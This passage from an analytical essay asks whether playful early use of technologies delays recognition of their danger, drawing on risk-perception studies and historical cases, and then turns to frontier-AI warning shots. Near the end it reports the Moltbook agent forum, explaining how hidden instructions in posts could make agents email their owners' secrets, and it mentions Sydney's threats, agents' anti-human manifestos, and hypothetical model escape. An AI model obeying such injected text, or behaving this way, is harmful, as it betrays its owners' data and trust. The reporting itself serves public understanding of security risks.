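*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports that judged risk in the 1978 data rose with dread (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) but was almost unrelated to newness (0.05). This casts doubt on part of a common summary of this work, that unfamiliar things seem riskier as well as dreaded ones.

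A 2013 repeat of the survey, with 75 Americans recruited online, produced a similar ranking of the 30 risks (the correlation was 0.83). This time newness did affect judged risk after adjustment for the other eight characteristics. Each step towards "new" on the seven-point scale added about 14 points of judged risk, on a scale where the least risky item got 10 and handguns, the riskiest, averaged 77. Each step towards "the people exposed know this risk precisely" added about 17 points. For a new toy that nobody understands yet, the newness would raise judged risk and the lack of knowledge would lower it, so it's hard to predict how people will judge it. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the effects of nine overlapping characteristics are hard to separate with only 30 items.

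Six of the 30 items were sports or pastimes. On average, participants rated the risk of bicycles at 20, swimming at 22, school and college football at 25, skiing at 29, hunting at 41 and mountain climbing at 42, compared with about 35 across all items. Most of the pastimes seemed safer than average, but people rated mountain climbing as riskier than commercial aviation (34). The fun of climbing had not hidden the danger of falling. X-rays, which do their damage slowly and invisibly, scored 20, the same as bicycles. How easily people can picture the harm may matter more than whether they enjoy the activity.

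Judging something dangerous is also different from wanting anything done about it. In 1978, the riskier people thought an item was, the safer they wanted it to be. By 2013 that relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The 2013 participants ranked handguns riskiest but on average considered their current level of risk about acceptable, even though just over half of the participants were Democrats. So an experiment showing that play reduced judged danger would not show that play delayed a law.

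### Seeing the good in a thing

In both surveys, an item's average risk had no clear relationship to its average benefit, but different people had rated the risks and the benefits. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked each of 382 people to rate both for 24 activities and technologies, including recent worries such as fake news on the internet. They found a very strong inverse relationship within individuals' answers, so the more benefit a person saw in something, the less danger they saw in it.

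People tend to judge a technology less risky when they think it more beneficial. This is odd, because a technology's benefits usually don't indicate its risks. If anything, the two should rise together, since people tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. The best-known explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people replace a hard question about risk with an easier one about how the technology makes them feel. Someone who feels good about a technology will then rate its benefits high and its risks low without having worked out either.

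Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this explanation in two ways. They reasoned that if feeling is a short cut, people should rely on it more when they have little time to think. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 hazards. About half could take as long as they liked, while the others had 5.2 seconds per rating.

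The researchers calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their scores were extreme. The average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is borderline, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten by the usual two-sided test.

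Comparing people's ratings of the same item gave a clearer result. The average correlation between judged benefit and judged danger was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and roughly zero without it, so hurried students who saw more benefit in alcohol also tended to see much less danger in it. Roller blades and surfing showed similar but smaller shifts, though neither correlation was statistically significant. Time pressure made no difference for swimming pools.

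The second experiment bears more directly on play because it changed what people thought of a technology. Finucane and colleagues gave 213 students at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Depending on the group, the texts argued that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. No text discussed both risks and benefits, but students rated both on ten-point scales before and after reading.

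Reading about a technology's risks often changed how people rated its benefits, and vice versa, which suggests that they didn't judge the two separately. After students read that nuclear power was low in risk, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though they had learned nothing new about its benefits.

The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the trials. In 45 per cent of those, the other rating changed as predicted, and in 23 per cent it changed in the opposite direction. The full predicted effect therefore appeared in fewer than a quarter of all trials.

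The main finding has survived a much larger test. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same texts. The other rating changed by these amounts:

| What the text said | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Judged risk fell by 0.62 |
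| Benefits are low | Judged risk fell by 0.14 (the theory predicted a rise) |
| Risks are high | Judged benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Judged benefit rose by 0.74 |

The experiment in the top row gives the best experimental support for the dulling claim. People who heard only good things about a technology judged it less dangerous than they had a few minutes earlier, although nobody had told them it was safe.

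The row below it makes the prediction for toys less certain. Calling a technology a toy implies that it is enjoyable but not very useful. According to the affect heuristic, the enjoyment should lower judged risk and the uselessness should raise it, but in the replication uselessness didn't raise it. If that result holds for toys, uselessness wouldn't offset the effect of enjoyment. But the texts praised nuclear power for supplying electricity and helping the economy, and a funny video may not produce the same kind of approval.

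News of danger also changed people's judgments more than news of benefits did. Someone who enjoyed an app and then read about its victims might change their mind quickly. That would fit the case of face-swapping, which worried nine in ten British adults even though many people knew it from harmless clips.

Feelings may not cause these effects. Neither study measured feelings between the text and the second rating, and Efendic and colleagues accept that a less emotional explanation remains possible. People may infer that a technology with large benefits must have passed some safety checks. Other work by Efendic suggests that how easily people can recall examples may affect risk judgments more than feelings do. If so, play would affect risk judgments mainly through the examples people remember from it.

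In the American half of the replication, the inverse relationship was slightly stronger among people who said they felt pleasant at the time. This may bear on play, which usually puts people in a good mood. But the researchers measured mood without trying to change it, so cheerful people may differ from gloomy ones in some other way that explains the result.

### When nothing bad happens

Playing with a technology involves both enjoying it and using it repeatedly without anyone getting hurt. The repeated harmless use could make people less careful even if they didn't enjoy it.

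The closest experiments concern near misses, in which only luck prevented a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose decisions on an imaginary space project had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, but rated the one who failed quite differently. They seem to have judged the decisions by their outcomes.

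In further experiments, participants made the risky decision themselves. In one by Dillon and Tinsley, everyone saw the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If play has the same effect, a survey of how likely people think harm is could fail to detect it.

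Near misses don't always reassure people. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, which found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster "that did not occur". Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened could make them more careful. For example, someone whose house a hurricane just missed may conclude that the house is safe, while a neighbour who finds a tree across the drive may buy insurance.

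*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), a laboratory study with real money, found no sign that near misses made people complacent. In the experiment, 160 people in Germany bought and sold insurance against a wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost an uninsured player 18 units of experimental money. A near miss was a spin that stopped on a field next to the losing one. Near misses made no significant difference to how people valued the insurance when other players' bids couldn't affect the price. When people traded with one another, buyers became more cautious after a near miss and offered about 0.26 units more, on average bids of a little over two units.

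The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. Everyone in the wheel experiment knew the exact odds and could see how close the wheel had come to the losing field. Heinrich and colleagues also point out that the earlier studies used hypothetical decisions. But people who play with a new technology rarely know the odds of harm, so their situation is more like the imaginary space mission.

Most playful uses of a technology, such as putting Nicolas Cage's face into a film, don't involve a near miss. One exception is a hobby drone passing close to an airliner, but American officials responded to such incidents by requiring registration, so they evidently didn't treat them as proof that drones were safe.

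Some loss of worry after harmless use is also reasonable. Suppose a technology hurts somebody once in every thousand uses. A person could then use it 100 times without incident with a probability of

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

If a dangerous technology has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 uses without causing harm, and a perfectly safe one is certain to, then by Bayes' rule 100 harmless uses should reduce the odds that the technology is dangerous by only about a tenth. Someone who has made 100 funny face swaps therefore has reason to worry slightly less, but nowhere near enough reason to stop worrying altogether.

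Even that small reduction applies only to harm that could have happened during the person's own use. Sexual deepfakes and cloned-voice fraud are deliberate, so a well-meaning user can make jokes with the software for years without learning what a stalker or a thief would do with it.

Experts can become used to danger as well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what she found when she studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were meant to hold back hot gas without being damaged. When gas eroded a seal on an early flight, engineers studied the damage and decided it was within a safe margin. Because the shuttle had come back, they saw the next case of erosion as normal and a somewhat worse one as a small departure from normal. By the time a seal failed completely and seven people died, NASA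 had for years been accepting damage that the design did not allow for. Vaughan argued that most of those involved were following the rules as they understood them, not knowingly risking lives. Her account strongly supports the idea that harmless repetition can dull judgment, but the engineers were working, not playing, and their machine was one of the most closely examined in the world. If repetition was enough there, it would probably be enough for a toy, and the fun might add very little.

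### Names, jokes and awe

A playful or harmless-sounding name is easier to study than years of use. In two surveys of the Australian public, reported in 2015, Reece Clothier and colleagues found that the term used for drones had very little effect on how risky or acceptable people considered them. Respondents were largely neutral about drones, rated them about as risky as aircraft with a pilot on board, and were most concerned that they didn't know enough about them.

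This is evidence against the idea that a label alone can make people complacent, at least for drones in those years. A word may have little effect on people who have hardly any opinion for it to change. A name can still affect the law even if it doesn't affect the public. American model flyers feared such a legal effect when officials began calling their planes "unmanned aircraft".

Jokes may have more effect than names. In an experiment published in 2011, Emily Moyer-Gusé and colleagues showed people a sitcom story about an unintended pregnancy, with or without jokes about the pregnancy. The jokes seemed to make the consequences look less serious. Those jokes were about the danger itself, whereas most early deepfake comedy had nothing to do with abuse or fraud. The closer parallel is probably the memes about Sydney, which made fun of the chatbot's threats.

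Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it, because they were more likely to find it magical and feel awe at what it did. Differences in how much people feared AI's effect on humanity did not explain the result. Delight may lead people to use a technology more without persuading them that it is harmless, as seems to have happened to the comedian Zach Silberberg with voice cloning.

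The study compared people with more and less knowledge, who surely differ in other ways, so it can't show how using a chatbot affects people's opinions. National polls have the same weakness.

It would help to question the same people before they first try a chatbot and again several months later, to see whether their worry changes after they start using it, and whether it changes more than among people who still haven't tried one. But people who choose to play with a new technology are probably more relaxed about it to begin with, and might have become calmer without using it. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign some people to play with it and others not to.

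### Playing by lot

None of these experiments introduced some people to a capability through play and others through serious use, then compared how dangerous the two groups thought it was. Such an experiment would test the dulling claim much better than one in which people read a text about natural gas, and it would be fairly easy to run.

Voice cloning would be a good choice, because its main danger is specific and the software is cheap. Researchers would recruit adults who had never used it and put them into three groups at random:

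- The playful group would make a celebrity's voice say something silly, with the celebrity's permission.
- The practical group would use the same voice to narrate a set of instructions.
- The third group would do an unrelated task and not use the software.

The first two groups would need the same software, the same amount of time and equally convincing results. Otherwise any difference between them might come from one group having seen a better fake.

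A few weeks later, everyone would estimate how likely it was that a criminal could imitate a member of their family, and say how much that worried them. The researchers would also need to measure caution, since a calm person may still be careful. They could check whether people had agreed on a safe word with their relatives, or phone volunteers who had consented to a surprise test and see whether they verified the caller's identity.

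The study should also measure how quickly people respond to bad news. Everyone could read the same series of reports, from a single doubtful case to a well-documented wave of fraud, and say after each whether they would support a binding rule. The playful group should need more reports than the practical group before saying yes if play delays recognition, and fewer if it alerts people. If those two groups give the same answers but differ from the third, the effect comes from having used the software at all, whether or not it was fun.

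The study would have to be quite large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, researchers need roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people in each group. For a small effect of d = 0.2, that comes to 392, or nearly 1,200 people in all, and more to allow for those who drop out.

In 2025 a team from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with it. The team studied loneliness and emotional dependence, but much the same design would work for studying judged danger.

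The experiment would be worth repeating with legislators' staff and safety engineers, because members of the public don't write the rules. In several of the histories, the public was worried well before the rule-makers were.

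## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the six histories, experts described the danger before the public began to play with the technology. The table below gives the four dates for each history and the time between them. Face-swapping has one row for the early apps and another for Grok. ChatGPT has a row for each of two dangers.

| Case | Playful use | Expert warning | Serious harm | Binding response | Play to response | Warning to response | Harm to response |
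|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe-shop X-rays | Mid-1920s | 1925 | 1950 | 1948 | About 23 years | 23 years | Response came first |
| Hobby drones | 2010 | 2002 | October 2016 | December 2016 | 6 years | 14 years | 2 months |
| Face-swap apps, 2015 to 2019 | December 2015 | December 2017 | December 2017 | February 2018 | 2 years | 2 months | 2 months |
| Grok, 2026 | December 2025 | December 2017 | By early January 2026 | January 2026 | Weeks | 8 years | Weeks |
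| Voice cloning | February 2023 | November 2016 | 2019 | February 2024 | 1 year | 7 years | Over 4 years |
| ChatGPT: false answers | December 2022 | November 2022 | Spring 2023 | December 2022 | 5 days | 2 weeks | Response came first |
| ChatGPT and Sydney: the models' own conduct | December 2022 | 1960 | Disputed | October 2023 | 11 months | 63 years | Not known |
| Companion chatbots (Character.AI) | Autumn 2022 | 1976 | February 2024 (cause never tried) | May 2025 | 2½ years | 49 years | 15 months |

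These lags are on the short side because the table counts the first binding response of any kind. For face-swapping, that is Reddit's ban on one forum, and for Grok, it is X's own limits on the feature, which did not end the abuse. Some starting dates are also debatable. AFP's *IS drone kills Kurdish fighters, hurts French troops* (2016) described the first Islamic State drone known to have killed anyone as a hobby plane with a styrofoam body, which strengthens the case for counting from model aeroplanes instead of quadcopters.

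In six of the eight rows, the warning came before the playful uses, so those uses can't have kept the first experts from seeing the danger. Some warnings were followed by very long waits, mostly because it took that long to build a machine that could do what the expert feared. Once there was a documented victim, a response usually followed within about a year. Voice cloning is the main exception, and its early harms were thefts, which were already illegal.

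The evidence supports different routes from play to delay in different cases, and in some it supports none:

- **Shoe-shop X-rays:** Children's enjoyment helped create a weak lobby for keeping the machines.
- **Hobby drones:** Congress gave recreational flyers lighter rules, partly because they lobbied for them.
- **Face-swap apps:** An innocent label later helped some apps stay on sale, but there is little sign that the early filters delayed anyone.
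- **Grok:** The joke may have made the company slower to act, by weeks at most.
- **Voice cloning:** No route has good support, since the warnings and the first thefts came years before the craze.
- **ChatGPT and Sydney:** Familiarity may have made later outbursts easier to dismiss, though play also brought the first ones to public notice.
- **Companion chatbots:** The developer used the entertainment label to justify a lower standard of care.

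The label is the only route with decent support in three cases. It worked through laws, shop policies and a company's own standards.

### Three hazards without a playful phase

Asbestos had no playful phase, and people still responded to its danger very slowly. Mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from the "magic mineral". In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and its particles looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons* volume, write that nobody refuted Deane's report and that officials ignored it.

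In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, after a government study found lung disease in 66 per cent of workers with at least 20 years in the job. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under those rules in 37 years. Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999, a century after Deane's warning.

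Leaded petrol got a faster response at first. In 1922, the year before it went on sale, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. In 1924 some of the workers who made the additive began to hallucinate, and about a dozen died (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, in the second *Late lessons* volume). New York banned sales of the fuel, and in May 1925 the manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended them everywhere.

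A committee then studied 252 people for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It urged the government to fund longer studies, but that never happened. Sales resumed, and the federal government did not issue rules to reduce the lead in petrol until 1973. The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. Kovarik writes in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* that fifty years passed before scientific, legal or regulatory challenges had any influence. This overlooks the 1925 suspension of sales, but it is a fair description of the response to the slow poisoning of the public.

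Scientists responded much sooner to recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, dates the first warning to 28 June 1971, when the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and Pollack feared that the result might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer school in Sicily a few weeks later, where about eighty people discussed the hazards with Berg over beer until midnight.

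Berg put off the work. After other researchers moved a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* in 1973, he and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 asking everyone to pause. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied. About 150 researchers met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*) and agreed to resume under strict conditions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. No law followed, but NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money.

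| | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical use | 1879 | 1923 | 1973 |
| First specific expert warning | 1898 | 1922 | 1971 |
| First documented serious harm | 1906 | 1924 | None |
| First binding response | 1931 | 1924 (New York's temporary ban); 1973 (lasting federal rules) | 1976 |
| Use to response | 52 years | Under 2 years, or 50 | 3 years |

So half a century can pass before a danger gets a lasting rule, even when no one used the technology for play. This doesn't refute the claim that play dulls people's sense of danger, but it means a long lag in a toy's history is weak evidence that play was responsible.

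Recombinant DNA shows that a serious technology can get a quick response, but it doesn't show that serious people judge danger well. It got the quickest lasting response of the three cases but posed the smallest danger, and within a few years researchers had found that the risks were minimal. Berg thought the early caution had helped the field succeed, and it did ease public fears.

### Complacency without fun

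Most of the mechanisms proposed to explain how play delays recognition of danger also operated in these serious industries. Seemingly harmless exposure reassured people about leaded petrol, for example. In 1925 Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings. A London shoe retailer made almost the same argument about his X-ray machine that year. At asbestos factories in the 1980s, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the people who could have proved the harm were dead or too ill to attend.

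Biologists had also become used to their hazards. Fredrickson recalls laboratories where people handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes, with a cotton plug to protect their mouths. They were doing serious work, and many had little training in handling germs.

A label can reassure without being playful. The makers of leaded petrol called the additive "ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and sales literature to avoid alarming the public.

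Being useful can also protect a dangerous product. An Ethyl executive called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that "asbestos can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". It badly underestimated the deaths, but asbestos did prevent fires, and anyone proposing a ban had to address that benefit. A comic face-swap has no comparable benefit. A toy may therefore be easier to ban than an equally dangerous tool, which would count against the dulling claim.

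Supporters of the playful technologies seem to have understood that usefulness was a better protection against regulation than play. Shops presented the X-ray machine as a scientific aid to fitting shoes, and members of Congress praised model flying for teaching families about engineering.

### Testing the other explanations

Leaded petrol gives the best evidence that visible harm gets a faster response than slow harm, because one product caused both. The same companies sold it, and the same health officials dealt with it. New York acted within weeks when workers died in straitjackets, but the gradual damage to children's brains went on for about fifty years before federal rules addressed it. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted in 1925 that conditions would worsen "so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government recognised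 the danger.

The other cases fit this pattern fairly well. Asbestos and shoe-shop X-rays also did their damage slowly, and both went decades without rules. The victim of a sexual deepfake or an exploding drone is obvious at once. But the three slow hazards are also the oldest, all on the market before 1930. Governments now have more regulators, and reporters can spread bad news faster, so the period may explain some of the difference.

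Slow harm is even harder to recognize when conditions are improving. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories became less dusty in the meantime. Whenever a study showed that past exposure had been deadly, a manager could reply that present exposure was much lower. It would take decades to find out whether it was low enough. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

The victims' influence seems to matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Asbestos killed factory workers, and one company was still paying some of their widows £1 a week decades after it had set that rate. With recombinant DNA, the people at most immediate risk were the researchers and their staff, who could stop the experiments themselves. The American telecoms regulator ruled on cloned voices soon after one was used to mislead voters, but years after one was used to help rob a company. Early X-ray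 workers are the best counterexample. Many were doctors and scientists, yet according to the European Environment Agency, an 1899 proposal to license radiographers was not acted on for many decades.

Several of the fastest responses came from those who could act without a new law. Stack Overflow's moderators could ban ChatGPT's answers, Reddit could close a forum, and NIH could withhold grants. Ofcom and the American telecoms regulator already had laws to apply. Existing authority fits the quick cases better than any other explanation, but it doesn't fit asbestos, where British factory inspectors had rules from 1931 and hardly enforced them.

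Industry opposition explains much of the delay in recognising the danger of leaded fuel. For about forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive's safety. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the fuel, on the grounds that it was entirely safe. After the geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that ordinary people carried far more lead than their ancestors had, he lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry.

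The lead lobby weakened when its members' interests diverged. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Federal rules followed three years later. No playful technology in the table had as strong a lobby. According to the Wisconsin Historical Society, Milwaukee was among the first cities to regulate shoe-shop X-ray machines, in November 1950, although the largest American maker was based there. The model flyers won an exemption from Congress, but it lasted less than seven years.

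Insurers may be a better guide to danger than the public or regulators. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, thirteen years before Britain had any rules on asbestos. ORAU also lists pressure from insurance companies among the reasons shoe-shop X-ray machines disappeared. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to pay attention. Yet American insurers later forgot what they had known about asbestos, and asbestos claims nearly ruined Lloyd's of London in the early 1990s.

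Speed of improvement does not explain the longest lags. The technologies that improved fastest, such as voice cloning and chatbots, had rules within a few years of becoming popular, while asbestos barely changed and went without rules for half a century. Fast improvement may still make a harmless product dangerous before anyone reassesses it, as happened with drones.

Slow harm and the lack of anyone both able and willing to act therefore explain the long delays better than playful early use does. Their effects are hard to separate from those of lobbying, because it is much easier for a company to cast doubt on the cause of a disease that takes thirty years to appear than on the cause of a death in its factory.

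### Why the table cannot measure the effect of play

The dates favour the alerting claim, but they are weak evidence because the comparison depends heavily on one decision about one hazard. The median time from play to response is about a year and a half across the eight playful rows. For the three serious hazards, the median time from first use to response is three years if New York's temporary ban on leaded petrol counts as a response, and fifty if it doesn't.

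The choice of hazards is an even bigger problem. Asbestos and leaded petrol are in the *Late lessons* volumes because authorities acted late, while recombinant DNA is famous because scientists acted early. According to PreventionWeb, five of the stories in the second volume show the benefits of a quick response, so serious hazards are not always neglected, but those five weren't chosen at random either.

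There are also too few cases to separate the possible explanations. Suppose each hazard either has or lacks six features: a playful start, visible harm, influential victims, a regulator with power to act, a strong lobby and rapid improvement. That gives 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations, but the two tables have only 11 entries between them. Nearly every comparison between a hazard with a playful start and one with a serious start therefore involves other differences too. The entries also aren't independent. Officials recognised Grok's danger quickly partly because they had learned about it from earlier deepfakes.

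A fair study would choose its technologies without knowing how they turned out. Researchers could pick years at random and list everything on show at the main toy fairs, every kit advertised in the hobby magazines and, for recent years, the most popular entertainment apps. They would then draw a random sample from the list. Most of the sample would probably be things like hula hoops and virtual pets, which never hurt many people.

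The researchers would then match each playful technology with a practical one from the same period that had similar abilities, such as a toy helicopter with a crop sprayer. People who did not know the study's purpose would search the newspapers, journals and official records of the time for warnings, injuries and rules. The study would follow each technology for the same length of time, perhaps twenty years. Any dangerous technology that still had no binding response at the end would stay in the count, because leaving it out would exclude the slowest responses.

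The harmless technologies would show how rare dangerous toys are, and would also help test whether play dulls people's sense of danger. If it does, people should be slower to notice real dangers in toys and less likely to raise false alarms about them, so harmless toys should have attracted fewer mistaken warnings than harmless tools. If they attracted just as many, but rules for dangerous toys still came later than rules for dangerous tools, the delay probably came from the law or lobbying rather than from how people judged the risk.

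Such a study would have to be large, because lags vary so much. The playful rows run from five days to 23 years, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms, which have a standard deviation of about 2.4. If play doubled the lag, it would raise the logarithm by 0.69, a difference of d = 0.29 standard deviations. The formula used earlier to plan a voice-cloning experiment then gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.29² ≈ 186

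dangerous technologies in each group, with the harmless ones on top. Leaving out the five-day response to ChatGPT's false answers reduces the number to about 100, and careful matching might reduce it further. There may not be that many disasters to study. Researchers could include smaller dangers, such as toys and household tools that manufacturers had to recall, and safety agencies already keep lists of those.

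## What this implies for warning signs from frontier AI

Many people who worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, hope for a warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe that prompts people to prevent something worse. For example, an AI system might cause a power cut, or a model might escape from its developer's computers. If people usually first meet a new AI capability as entertainment, they may not recognise such an event when it happens.

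### Eight conditions

In August 2026 a group of writers who want an immediate halt to frontier development posted a framework on the forum LessWrong for predicting whether a warning shot would work. By "work" they meant that it would lead to effective action against superintelligence, AI that is more capable than people. They set out eight conditions:

- Likely: the event is plausible enough to happen at all.
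- Timely: it comes while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- Visceral: people notice it, and it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it happens over a short period, so that people share a single moment.
- Unexpected: it contradicts what its audience believed.
- Attribution: people think AI caused it, whether or not AI did.
- Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
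- Response ready: somebody has already worked out a policy and is pressing for it.

The writers graded several imagined disasters on the first seven, leaving out the eighth because it depends little on the kind of event. A pandemic that began with AI's help would be visceral and sudden. But investigators might never establish AI's part in it, as with the origin of COVID-19, and governments would probably want more AI to fight the next one. An AI cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but people have heard warnings about such attacks for years, and the likely response would be to buy better AI for defence. The writers concluded that there may well never be a warning shot that gets an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one.

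Seven conditions are a lot to meet at once. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

The real figure would be higher, because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a sudden event is more likely to be visceral. The calculation also treats every condition as necessary, but biologists paused their work on recombinant DNA without any injury or public outcry.

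The backlash condition depends on what someone wants to happen. Suppose a cyberattack led governments to protect hospitals and power stations properly but to put no limits on AI. That would be a failure under the framework, but a success to someone who thinks better defences are the right answer.

### What play does to the conditions

A playful first release mainly makes the "sudden" and "unexpected" conditions harder to meet. Someone who has seen many harmless versions of a capability will be less startled by a harmful one, and may not notice when the capability became dangerous. People who laughed at Sydney's threats may be less shocked by threats from a model that could carry them out. Play may also weaken the backlash, since users grow fond of a product and complain when its maker restricts it.

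But play can make small incidents more likely and earlier, while models are still weak. Large numbers of people making silly requests will find faults that a company's testers missed. Play may also help people recognize when AI caused an incident, because those who have used a chatbot know roughly what it can do. When Grok edited photos of women to put them in bikinis, the source was clear because Grok posted the pictures under its own name.

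So playful releases probably produce more warnings, but each makes less of an impression. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. ChatGPT complicates this, because people treated it as a toy and most of them still found it sudden and unexpected. Surprise seems to fade because people have seen earlier versions, which would also happen with a dull product.

Two events in early 2026 make a useful comparison. One reached the public as a spectacle, and the other as an official warning.

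### A social network for machines

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. People were meant to watch but not post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents debated whether they were conscious, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI progress moves beyond human control.

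The security firm Wiz examined Moltbook because the site had gone viral, and found a serious security flaw within minutes. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the code every visitor's browser downloads contained a key to the site's database. Such a key is normally safe to publish because the database restricts what each user can read, but Moltbook's database lacked those restrictions. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all the code. Anyone with the key could read the login tokens of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, and could rewrite any post. Wiz reported the problem late on 31 January, and Moltbook's team fixed the last flaw about three hours later.

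The power to rewrite posts was worrying because agents read them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a text, and an agent that reads it may obey them. Many of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that people also used as a personal assistant. The programmer Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" in agents that have access to private data, read untrusted text and can send messages out. One malicious post could make such an agent email its owner's secrets to a stranger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that Moltbook was Willison's "current pick for 'most likely to result in a Challenger disaster'". The loss of Challenger is the standard example of normalization of deviance.

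George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that the agents' conversations were mostly a performance and partly faked, but also a live demonstration of everything security researchers had warned about. He said it deserved attention "as a warning, not a celebration".

The most frightening posts were poor evidence about AI. Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and a person could easily post while posing as an agent. Li tried to tell the two apart by timing. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any moment. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li calculated

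coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. An account that posts at random times scores about 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 per cent of the total) and accounts above 1 as influenced by people (54.8 per cent), and left the rest unclassified. None of the six viral themes that Li traced to their origins started with a clearly autonomous agent.

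Timing is an imperfect test of human involvement. An owner can tell an agent to write manifestos and leave it to post them on schedule, and an agent may post irregularly because its server keeps failing. Li's best check came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts came back first, as we would expect if attentive people were running them. But other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, were not significantly related to timing.

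*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) described the agents' religion and government as spontaneous, which Li's results make doubtful. It also found that pro-human sentiment outnumbered anti-human sentiment by 21 to 1, so the manifestos were unusual, whoever wrote them. Hostile posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, drew six times as much engagement as normal ones.

Moltbook's comic side quickly drew specialists to the security problem, as the alerting claim predicts. It may have been less helpful to everyone else. Many people credited AI with things humans had done, then learned they had been fooled, and they may be slower to believe the next report. There was also little backlash. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported the sale six weeks after the launch. Willison expected demand for such assistants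 to grow now that people had seen what an unrestricted one could do.

### A model that began as a warning

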